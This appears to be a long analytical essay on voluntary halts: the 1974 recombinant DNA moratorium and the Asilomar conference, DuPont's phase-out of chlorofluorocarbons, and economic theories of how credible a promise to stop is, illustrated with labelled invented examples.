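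In the published version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards to match the estimated risk. They described four levels of laboratory. The lowest needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the highest had airlocks, showers and filtered air. They also wanted biologists doing riskier experiments to use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

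| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement of February 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic resistance in bacteria that cause human disease | Defer | Moderate-risk or high-risk laboratory |
| Toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| DNA from animal viruses | Defer | Moderate-risk laboratory, with weakened bacteria unless the DNA is a purified, harmless segment |
| Random fragments of mammal or bird DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory, with weakened bacteria |
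| DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | Weigh carefully | Low-risk laboratory, with the safest bacteria available |
| DNA from highly dangerous microbes | Not singled out | Defer |

The moratorium lasted seven months if counted from the letter to the end of the conference on 27 February 1975, or almost 23 months if counted to the first full NIH guidelines, which came out on 23 June 1976. Federally funded laboratories could start again after the conference because the NIH's own committee had adopted interim rules based on the conference's statement by 28 February.

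There is a case for counting the moratorium as longer. The Asilomar rules were explicitly provisional, and toxin genes stayed off limits. Biologists who wanted to clone most kinds of animal virus DNA still had to wait, because the weakened bacteria they needed did not exist yet, though the organisers expected them "in the near future". For mammal DNA, the rules became stricter when the moratorium ended, because the letter had asked only for careful thought.

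Seven months is the better figure for the moratorium itself, because the scientists who had stopped then met, as they had said they would, and agreed that most of the work could resume. After that, biologists worked under rules that banned a few experiments, and in the United States their main funder was already involved.

### Was it "universally observed"?

In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium "was universally observed". Maxine Singer had helped Berg organise the Asilomar conference, so this is the organisers' own assessment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also uses the phrase but gives no further evidence. A more cautious account in *Issues in Science and Technology* says that most researchers complied.

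There was no register of experiments and no inspector, so the case for compliance rests on the fact that no breach came to light. This is some evidence of compliance, because biologists earn credit by publishing, and a paper based on a deferred experiment would have exposed its authors. Yi criticizes the participants' commercial motives and records later misconduct in detail, but reports no breach during the seven months. At least one signatory, David Baltimore, also set aside his own polio studies that used the new technique.

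The letter had support in Europe before it appeared. Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, previewed it at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the audience generally agreed with him. Britain set up an expert committee the day after publication. By that autumn Ken Murray's group in Edinburgh had put mammal DNA into a virus that infects bacteria, a kind of experiment the letter had only asked biologists to weigh.

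Some Europeans suspected that the Americans would cheat. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, recalled in May 1975 that a colleague had called the moratorium a "closed shop". According to this theory, the Americans had their first interesting results, would probably keep exploring them in private, and were using the moratorium to keep everybody else out. Weissmann did not vouch for the theory, and nothing suggests that it was true, but the Europeans had no way to check.

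The Soviet Union is a better reason to doubt the word "universally". Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that it had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. The lack of reported breaches from Soviet laboratories is therefore very weak evidence that they complied, though the programme does not prove that Soviet scientists did any of the deferred experiments before February 1975. Chinese scientists did not attend Asilomar. The claim is probably sound for the laboratories in North America and Western Europe that knew one another's work, but it is a guess for the rest.

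Many of those who complied did so unwillingly. Philip Abelson, the editor of Science, feared that the debate would alarm the public and lead to harmful restrictions on research, although his journal had printed the letter. Niels Jerne, a leading immunologist, declined to take an active part in organising Asilomar and eventually resigned from the committee, possibly because he disagreed with the whole idea. Watson already regretted signing the letter and went to Asilomar wanting the moratorium lifted, with or without guidelines.

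### What held it together

A handful of laboratories could do this work, and they depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory had become a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that he and Boyer used. Others phoned Berg for materials, and he would question them about what he called "some kind of horror experiment". All three men signed the letter, so a newcomer who wanted to ignore it would often have had to ask a signatory for supplies.

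This advantage would not have lasted. Berg said that Cohen and Boyer's method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", and Watson thought a child could master it. A moratorium lasting several years would have had to hold across far more laboratories than the 1974 moratorium did.

Funding also came from few sources. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and supported some European laboratories. It imposed no rule during the seven months, but it awarded grants on the advice of other scientists in the field. A biologist who defied the letter might soon have needed its supporters to approve his next project.

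The halt was also a small sacrifice for most people. It covered a few kinds of experiment, and everyone could see roughly when it would end. Meanwhile, they could plan, write up results and work on other DNA. Seven months is a short delay in a research career, although losing a race by seven months can hurt, as Berg had found.

The hope of heading off legislation also kept the biologists united. *Trust in Science*, an article on the proposed ban on editing human embryos, quotes Berg recalling that they feared "crippling restrictions" on their field. That fear may help explain why people who thought the danger was imaginary went along with the moratorium.

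### A patent filed during the halt

In May 1974 the New York Times reported on the frog experiment and the prospect of bacteria that would make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and went to see Cohen. Cohen hesitated but eventually accepted the argument that universities should not leave the profits to private industry. On 24 June, a month before the letter came out, he gave the university a formal description of the invention. In November, with the filing deadline close and the moratorium in force, Stanford applied for a patent naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors.

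Morrow was not named, although he was first author of the frog paper. He refused to sign away his claim and wrote to Berg about the application in January 1975. Berg was horrified, by Cobb's account. On 10 February, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator that the biochemists were worried about how the university's motives would look if it filed for a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They discussed abandoning the application or handing it to an outside body, but Stanford went ahead.

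Berg decided not to tell the conference about the patent application. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of an article by Cobb in Nature, the news would have made the scientists appear to want any safety rules at all, just to end the moratorium and make money. Robert Helling, another co-author who had been left off the application, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

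The filing did not break a promise, because the letter was about experiments. Cohen wrote at the time that the university had initiated it and that he would not gain personally. The rules don't seem to have favoured him either. Stanley Falkow, who helped to draft the proposals on plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions were falling on people who worked with microorganisms, as Cohen did. The problem was that two of the eleven people who asked everyone else to wait stood to be named as inventors of the technique, and most of those who agreed to wait did not know this.

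Commerce was therefore closer to the moratorium than the usual account suggests, but the biologists were delaying possible income rather than cutting off existing income. The patent office accepted most of the claims on the method in an initial decision on 31 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines came out. The patent, which the office granted in 1980, brought in about $255 million over its lifetime.

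### The NIH guidelines and the race for insulin

The guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical protection, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and an exit shower). They also set three levels of biological protection. At the middle level, biologists had to use altered *E. coli* of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH enforced the guidelines, which were not law, by threatening to withhold its grants, so it could not enforce them on companies that paid for their own research.

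Critics pointed out the gap at once. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters carried a sign reading "public debate before private profit". Stanford had offered a partial answer in June 1976, when Cohen told a symposium that the university would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. But Stanford did not have a patent until 1980, and by January of that year the NIH had moved nearly all experiments to its lowest level of concern. Reimers had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists.

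Compliance was already slipping by early 1977, when a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF used a plasmid called pBR322 in work on the rat insulin gene. The NIH had approved the plasmid but had not yet certified it, and he did not realise that he needed both. The cloning ran from 16 January to 3 March. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones long enough to show that one contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the successful clones, and the university investigated only after rumours had spread.

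The group then published a paper in Science describing an experiment with a different plasmid. The NIH had certified that plasmid only three weeks before the researchers finished, and Yi also reports that some people doubted anyone could have done the work so fast.

The episode came two years after the moratorium ended, though it is sometimes mentioned as a breach of it. It is more useful as a comparison, because the same small profession, some of it in the same buildings, had apparently kept to an informal request in 1974 and then broken a written rule backed by a funder. The rule was more complicated, and the first mistake seems to have been an honest one. But by 1977 several groups were racing to clone insulin, and stopping for a few months could have meant losing to Harvard or Genentech. One UCSF microbiologist blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". An observer who spent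 that period in Boyer's laboratory wrote that not knowing the NIH rules seemed almost chic among the young scientists.

The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene, and Boyer did not want to work in one. Because the guidelines were concerned with unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA, Genentech could lawfully avoid this requirement by hiring chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an artificial gene from scratch. In September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin. Although the guidelines did not bind Genentech, they influenced its work, partly because its early experiments took place in Boyer's university laboratory. Yi argues that without Asilomar another group might have produced human insulin in bacteria first.

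In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a mandatory three-month halt to recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it later wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. Scheffler (2025) argues that events like these helped commercial biotechnology to operate rather than hindering it. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

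European molecular biologists pressed the NIH to relax its guidelines. At a hearing in December 1977, one of their representatives told American officials that European laboratories were already doing studies that the United States still barred. France had approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory that American rules allowed only in P4. Participants in an American and European workshop in January 1978 concluded that cloning virus DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and the NIH loosened its guidelines that December. The scientific case for loosening them was good, but the fear of falling behind clearly contributed to the decision.

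### What the participants and historians made of it

In 1977, Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and himself a jackass for signing. As far as anyone can tell, he was right about the danger. Berg and Singer accept that the people who saw no risk have won the argument, since biologists have done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Direct evidence also comes from European researchers, who tested bacterial plasmids carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus and found that none was as infectious as the virus DNA on its own (Cassata and de Chadarevian).

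Berg changed his mind about the moratorium more than once. Asked on television in March 1977 whether he had any regrets, he said it had been the right thing to do at the time, but he did not know what he would do if he had it to do over again. He told a senator the same year that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous". By 1995 he was defending the moratorium. Berg and Singer argue that scientists gained from being open and careful, because officials then accepted guidelines that were strict at first but easy to loosen, and Congress did not intervene. Baltimore agreed in 2025 that things would have gone much worse without the moratorium.

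That defence is hard to test. Public alarm might have been worse if biologists had pressed on and a newspaper had uncovered their private worries. But the scientists' own warning brought in the mayors and the senators. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the worst of the dispute, describes half a decade of recriminations after Asilomar, and he thought the scientists had put their freedom at risk by restricting themselves. Both accounts fit what happened. The case for the moratorium has to rest on what a sensible person could have known in 1974, when nobody had done the tests, because it did not prevent a known disaster.

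Historians have mostly objected to the agenda. Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were "not competent" to weigh the risks and benefits of their experiments, which he considered a decision for society. He recalled in 2025 that most of them had been excited about doing the work (Connecticut Public (2025)).

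Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out on purpose, partly for lack of time and partly because human applications were speculative and distant. This is a fair answer, since the meeting lasted three and a half days and the group barely agreed on laboratory safety. It was very unlikely to settle eugenics as well.

That answer is weaker for weapons and money, because neither was a distant concern. A 1972 treaty had supposedly dealt with biological weapons, but the Soviet programme continued regardless. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and would have known what to ask, was not at the conference. The patent application was already three months old, and researchers from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended.

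Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy as its model of scientists governing themselves rather than its particular rules. Berg came to doubt that anyone could use the model again, because he thought a conference seeking consensus among the contentious views of later years would end in acrimony and stagnation (InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*).

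## Forgone profit and DuPont's exit from chlorofluorocarbons

DuPont had a product line to lose, whereas IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up very little revenue in 2020 and the biologists of 1974 were not selling anything. In 1988 DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), demand for them was growing, and most of their uses had no proven replacement. Even so, DuPont had good reason to expect that it would eventually earn more from the replacements than it had from CFCs.

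### The chemicals and the company

CFCs are small carbon compounds that contain chlorine and fluorine. Researchers at General Motors discovered them in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They cost less than other early refrigerants and were safer to breathe. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts.

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine. The same chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from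 ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed this theory in 1974. By then the British scientist James Lovelock had worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy that drew on help from DuPont officials.

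### The pledge of 1975 and the years of lobbying

In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some chlorofluorocarbons endangered health by depleting ozone. The advertisement did not specify what would count as reputable evidence or who would judge it. Microsoft's condition for selling facial recognition to police has the same weakness.

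About two weeks later, according to Greenpeace's critique *Du Pont*, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont helped pay for academic research on the theory and asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

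In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other consumer goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. American producers then had excess factory capacity. For over a decade they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation, while European producers kept supplying aerosol makers at home.

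DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) estimates that it spent $15 million on the search, while *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) estimates about $70 million. DuPont found several candidates, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought producers and users together. Linden explains that small businesses in every congressional district had more influence on politicians than a few chemical companies could. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November, regulation became less likely, and DuPont almost stopped its research on substitutes.

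The science had also become less alarming. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from well over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. Concern for the evidence or for profit alone might have led a company to slow its research at this point. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, gave a commercial reason for the decision, saying the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

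DuPont's conduct over the next few years is harder to defend. Its representatives repeatedly told scientists at meetings that the CFC market was "mature". This mattered because the lower forecasts assumed flat production, while production grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed DuPont, later said that the industry had been "stating lies". DuPont's managers said they did not know until 1986 that the market would grow, and one of them noted that the figures for 1980 to 1983 looked flat. That is a reasonable excuse for 1983, a year after a deep recession, but a weak one for 1985, especially as DuPont had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production.

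### Support for limits in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine was the cause. But the "hole" alarmed the public far more than forecasts of gradual thinning had.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the standard atmospheric models with growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted. On 26 September DuPont issued a position statement signed by Joseph Glas, who ran its Freon division. He wrote that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and that DuPont supported a United Nations agreement to do so. He still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, so he asked for a limit on growth and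 had not accepted that production must end.

DuPont also said in the statement that it believed alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years, given the right incentives, but that neither customers nor regulators had yet provided any. Companies would not buy a substitute at several times the price while CFCs were legal and plentiful.

In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required its members to halve CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty. The company had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and preferred an international compromise to stricter rules in the United States alone.

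### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert refused on 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut back production. On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

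DuPont seems to have announced the goal of phasing out CFCs without a year-by-year schedule and then set a target date within weeks. The Los Angeles Times wrote in April 1988 that the company "gave no timetable", but the same article, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, quotes a spokeswoman who expected DuPont to phase out most CFCs by the "end of the century" if it could develop nontoxic substitutes and a way to manufacture them. Later that year Glas described a commitment to a total phase-out "by the turn of the century", according to the abstract of *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. The condition about substitutes matters more than the date, because it suggests that DuPont might have kept producing CFCs if the new chemicals had failed.

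### How production ended

DuPont later brought its phase-out date forward twice and then delayed it once. In January 1990 it had told Congress that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to a House committee report quoted by the Cry Wolf Project. In October 1991, citing new findings on ozone loss, it adopted 1996 as its own target (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)). The findings had become more alarming in those 21 months, but DuPont was also much closer to having alternative products to sell. In March 1993 it said it would complete the phase-out by the end of 1994.

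The Clinton administration's EPA then asked DuPont to keep making CFCs. Supermarket News reported that DuPont agreed to produce CFC refrigerants until the end of 1995, with an option to make up to 84 million pounds. The director of engineering at the supermarket chain Giant Food compared the request to asking DuPont to slam the car into reverse while driving down the street, which DuPont's spokeswoman called "a pretty fair statement". The EPA probably made the request because millions of existing refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed refilling.

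| When | DuPont's target for ending CFC production | What governments required or had announced |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1988 | About 2000, if substitutes worked | A cut of half by the end of the century |
| October 1991 | 1996 | An end by 2000 |
| March 1993 | End of 1994 | An end by the close of 1995 |
| Later in 1993 | End of 1995, at the EPA's request | An end by the close of 1995 |

American CFC production stopped on 31 December 1995, according to *CFCs*, a page from Honeywell, another refrigerant maker. As an exception, the final rule that EPA (1993) announced let American companies make extra CFCs for developing countries, which had until 2010 to stop. Greenpeace noted that DuPont's April 1992 advertisement had promised to end sales only in the "US and other developed countries".

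By the time DuPont stopped producing CFCs, the law required it to. But DuPont had voluntarily committed to ending production in March 1988, about two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. At the time, the treaty required only that production be cut by half. The announcement did not require any particular cut that year. It was a phase-out in the strict sense, and it ended with DuPont's exit from CFCs, though the company stayed in the refrigerant business.

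### What DuPont gave up

CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most widely used CFCs, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Any competent chemical company could make them, and DuPont had to offer large customers steep discounts. The substitutes were difficult to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most small producers out. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Most users could tolerate the increase, because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

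Glas said that with $3 billion of CFCs sold each year and regulation about to eliminate 70 percent of those sales, "there is a tremendous market potential".

An example with invented numbers shows why forgone profit depended on regulation. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of a CFC a year at 50 cents a pound, and each pound costs 45 cents to make, so it earns $5 million a year. Its substitute sells for five times as much, $2.50 a pound, and costs $2.10 to make, so the company earns 40 cents a pound before spending $6 million a year on research and new plants. In the table, forgone profit is the profit from the CFC minus the profit from the substitute.

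| Invented case | Substitute sold | Profit from the CFC | Profit from the substitute | Forgone profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stops every producer | 40 million pounds | $5 million | $10 million | −$5 million (a gain) |
| Only this company stops | 2 million pounds | $5 million | −$5.2 million | $10.2 million |
| Regulation stops every producer, but the substitute fails its safety tests | None | $5 million | −$6 million | $11 million |

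The company needs to sell 27.5 million pounds of the substitute to match its old profit. Its sales volume can therefore fall by more than 70 percent without reducing its profit, provided its customers cannot keep buying CFCs from other producers.

Exit was less favourable to DuPont in one respect, because by March 1988 the Montreal Protocol was about to make CFCs scarce and therefore more valuable. The EPA estimated that American producers could make $7.2 billion in extra profit from the resulting price rises (Los Angeles Times, *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*). An analyst at the brokerage Smith Barney estimated that DuPont's CFC profits were 50 percent higher in 1987 than in 1986 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*).

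In the invented example, if quotas halved the company's CFC sales to 50 million pounds but raised the price to 70 cents a pound, it would earn $12.5 million a year from CFCs. Switching completely to the substitute would then cost it $2.5 million a year. DuPont denied that it expected any windfall, and Congress taxed these profits from 1990 anyway. A slow phase-out largely spared DuPont from choosing between CFCs and their replacements, because it could sell the last, more expensive CFCs while it built plants for the replacements.

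### The risks DuPont took

The bet on substitutes could have failed. Two days after the announcement, DuPont was at least five years from selling replacements for the main refrigerants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The company's best hope was HFC-134a, a compound with no chlorine. Steed told the newspaper there were no guarantees, and that a promising solvent had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

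Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested some later writers' assumption that DuPont already had substitutes ready before the 1987 Montreal Protocol. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. The counts were low and flat before 1987 and rose gradually after the treaty. Patents eventually reached about five times the level predicted by a comparison with similar industrial chemicals. A second statistical method gave a smaller increase, of about 135 percent.

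Companies did not file a burst of patents immediately after the treaty, as they should have if they had been hiding finished inventions until it made them valuable. Dugoua's study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, covers the whole industry, so it can't rule out that DuPont privately knew more than its rivals, but it makes a secret breakthrough unlikely. In 1988 DuPont had a list of candidate substitutes, a research programme from the 1970s that it had revived in 1986, and more money than most of its competitors. It spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and its total investment passed $500 million by 1993.

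Some of the customers DuPont expected for its CFC substitutes never bought them. Electronics companies had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and these sales were the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Many of these companies switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a substitute. European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than DuPont's type of substitute. Greenpeace helped launch a refrigerator in Germany that also used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such refrigerators had 90 percent of the household market there.

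Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the market for substitutes kept shrinking as customers found ways to do without them. DuPont's actual profit from the switch may therefore have been well below what it hoped for in 1986, though its hopes matter more for judging its motives.

### Why did DuPont stop?

People still argue about how DuPont handled chlorofluorocarbons. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school teaching case, asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s and whether others should copy its strategy.

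DuPont said it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that "not one time that week" in March 1988 did anyone discuss the financial effect of the decision. Heckert said that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". The timing supports their account, since the decision came nine days after the panel's report. The panel had also found new evidence, because until then the clearest ozone losses had been over Antarctica.

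Falkner doubts that the report alone explains DuPont's decision. The report did not settle whether CFCs had caused all of the ozone loss, and it did not recommend a policy. DuPont could have insisted, as most companies that used CFCs did, that the Montreal Protocol was a reasonable precaution. Falkner thinks managers saw that regulation would become stricter and wanted to help design it.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont made the important decision in 1986, when its managers already understood that limits on CFCs would create a market for more profitable chemicals. If so, Bedsole could have been telling the truth, because nobody would have needed to discuss money again in March 1988. The report would explain why DuPont acted that month, while the expected profits would explain why it was ready to act at all.

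Other writers stress the harm to competitors. A Cato Institute article uses DuPont as an example of a company that improved its environmental record to encourage rules that raised its rivals' costs. Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, models a similar idea mathematically. Two companies choose whether to invest in clean technology, then lobby a government that sets a pollution tax, and finally sell their products. Under some conditions, one company invests and lobbies for a high tax because the tax will shift customers to it from its rival. It would not have invested without the chance to lobby.

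Such a strategy can make sense in the model, but that doesn't establish that DuPont followed it. Grey also dates DuPont's change of position to March 1988, but the company had called for international limits 18 months earlier. He claims only that profit was probably one of several motives, and refers to Smith (1998) for a detailed discussion of the others.

DuPont may also have acted for ethical reasons. In his letter to the senators, Heckert cited a long-established company policy against making any product that people could not make, use and dispose of safely. Taken literally, that policy obliged DuPont to stop selling a dangerous product whatever the cost, and DuPont did commit to stopping before any law required it and before it had a proven substitute. But the spokeswoman's condition in April 1988 is hard to reconcile with the policy, because CFCs would have been just as dangerous if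 HFC-134a had failed.

Greenpeace objects equally to the substitutes DuPont sold next. The two main groups were HCFCs, which still contain chlorine and destroy some ozone, and HFCs, which do neither but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups pressed Congress to restrict HCFCs in 1990, DuPont argued that a ban would leave many customers using CFCs for longer. This was a serious argument because the available HCFCs did much less damage to ozone than CFCs, but DuPont also had a financial interest in making it, having invested heavily in HCFCs.

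### Patents and the missing evidence

A popular theory is that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents had expired. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies wanted to sell "new, more profitable compounds". DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced the decision.

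The timing makes the denial plausible. American patents then lasted 17 years, so any patents on the original discoveries of the 1920s and 1930s had run out decades before 1986. Their expiry around 1950 can't explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986 or 1988. But the lack of patents helps explain why CFCs had become a low-margin business, and in that weaker sense Tolba was probably right.

Internal documents could settle more of the dispute, especially any profit forecasts that managers saw in 1986, records of when they saw them, and any plan for what DuPont would do if the substitutes failed. If managers approved the phase-out while expecting to lose money, the ethical explanation would be much stronger. If they saw a forecast of higher profits before they accepted the scientific case for limits, DuPont's claim to have followed the science would look weak.

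Without those records, the best evidence comes from times when safety and profit conflicted. DuPont shelved its substitutes when there was no market for them and defended HCFCs when it planned to sell them. It did write off the toxic solvent before the tests were complete, but selling a solvent known to be poisonous would also have been bad business. Economic interest explains more of the record than any other motive. Still, the scientists who recommended the phase-out may have been sincere, and DuPont might not have acted as early as March 1988 without them.

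### A halt that pays for itself

DuPont's announcement was useful whatever its motive. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. In September 1988 he called for a complete phase-out, the first time he had said countries must go beyond the Montreal Protocol (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). Falkner credits DuPont with shifting the international debate from reducing CFCs to eliminating them. By the final year of production, output was about 10 percent of its 1986 level, according to the abstract of *Final production year left a dribble of CFCs*.

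A halt can therefore be voluntary and useful without being a sacrifice. *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) argues from a range of cases that environmental regulation works best when the companies it covers gain from it. People who want a company to stop doing something may achieve more by making the alternative profitable than by appealing to its conscience.

The drawback is that such a company may wait until stopping is profitable. DuPont promised in 1975 to act on reputable evidence, but committed to a phase-out only once a treaty was about to create a market for its substitutes. Linden estimates that producers worldwide made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988.

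## What makes a promise to stop credible

DuPont's 1988 promise is easy to believe in hindsight, because the company had good reason to expect to earn more by keeping it. Most companies that consider a pause would lose money for as long as it lasted. Rivals and the public need some other reason to expect such a company to still be holding back in three years.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom to choose. For example, a man wants to buy a house for $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. If he says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he bets a third person $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the enforceable contract. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the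 house is worth to him. The seller believes him because the bet has made $16,000 his actual limit.

A company that promises a pause has to convince people that it will keep its promise. Schelling notes that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right helps a company borrow, because few people would lend money to a company that they could not take to court.

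Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their commitments credible. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later if they don't follow through, or sink costs by spending money now that they can't recover whatever they do. A company ties its hands by agreeing to pay damages if it resumes the halted activity, and sinks costs by building a factory for a substitute. Some actions do both, as Slantchev argues about military moves.

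In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He admits that real leaders sometimes bluff and that the model does not explain why. One possible reason, at least for companies, is that nobody checks later whether they kept their word.

A promise to stop can be sincere without being credible. Executives who mean it may still resume the work when money runs short, or their successors may feel no attachment to it. Even a cynical company can make a credible promise if breaking it would ruin the company. A record of keeping a promise does not prove much if, like Microsoft's, the promise cost almost nothing to keep.

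### The gain from resuming and the loss from breaking a promise

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied agreements that no court or other outsider enforces. Each party leaves when it would gain more by leaving at once than it expects to gain by staying. Applied to a corporate pause, this means a company keeps its promise while the gain from resuming is smaller than the loss from breaking its word. The gain is mainly the profit the company is forgoing. The loss might include damages, angry customers, staff who resign and stricter treatment by regulators.

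Suppose that a company that broke its promise by resuming in the first year would gain $20 million from the technology and lose $80 million from the damage to its reputation. Each year, the gain grows by half as the technology improves, and the loss shrinks by a fifth as public attention moves elsewhere.

| Year | Gain from resuming ($ million) | Loss from breaking the promise ($ million) | Does the pause hold? |
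|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | 64 | Yes |
| 3 | 45 | 51.2 | Yes, narrowly |
| 4 | 67.5 | 41 | No |

The company keeps its promise for three years and breaks it in the fourth, though its managers may be just as honest as they were at the start. An observer in the second year would see a perfect record.

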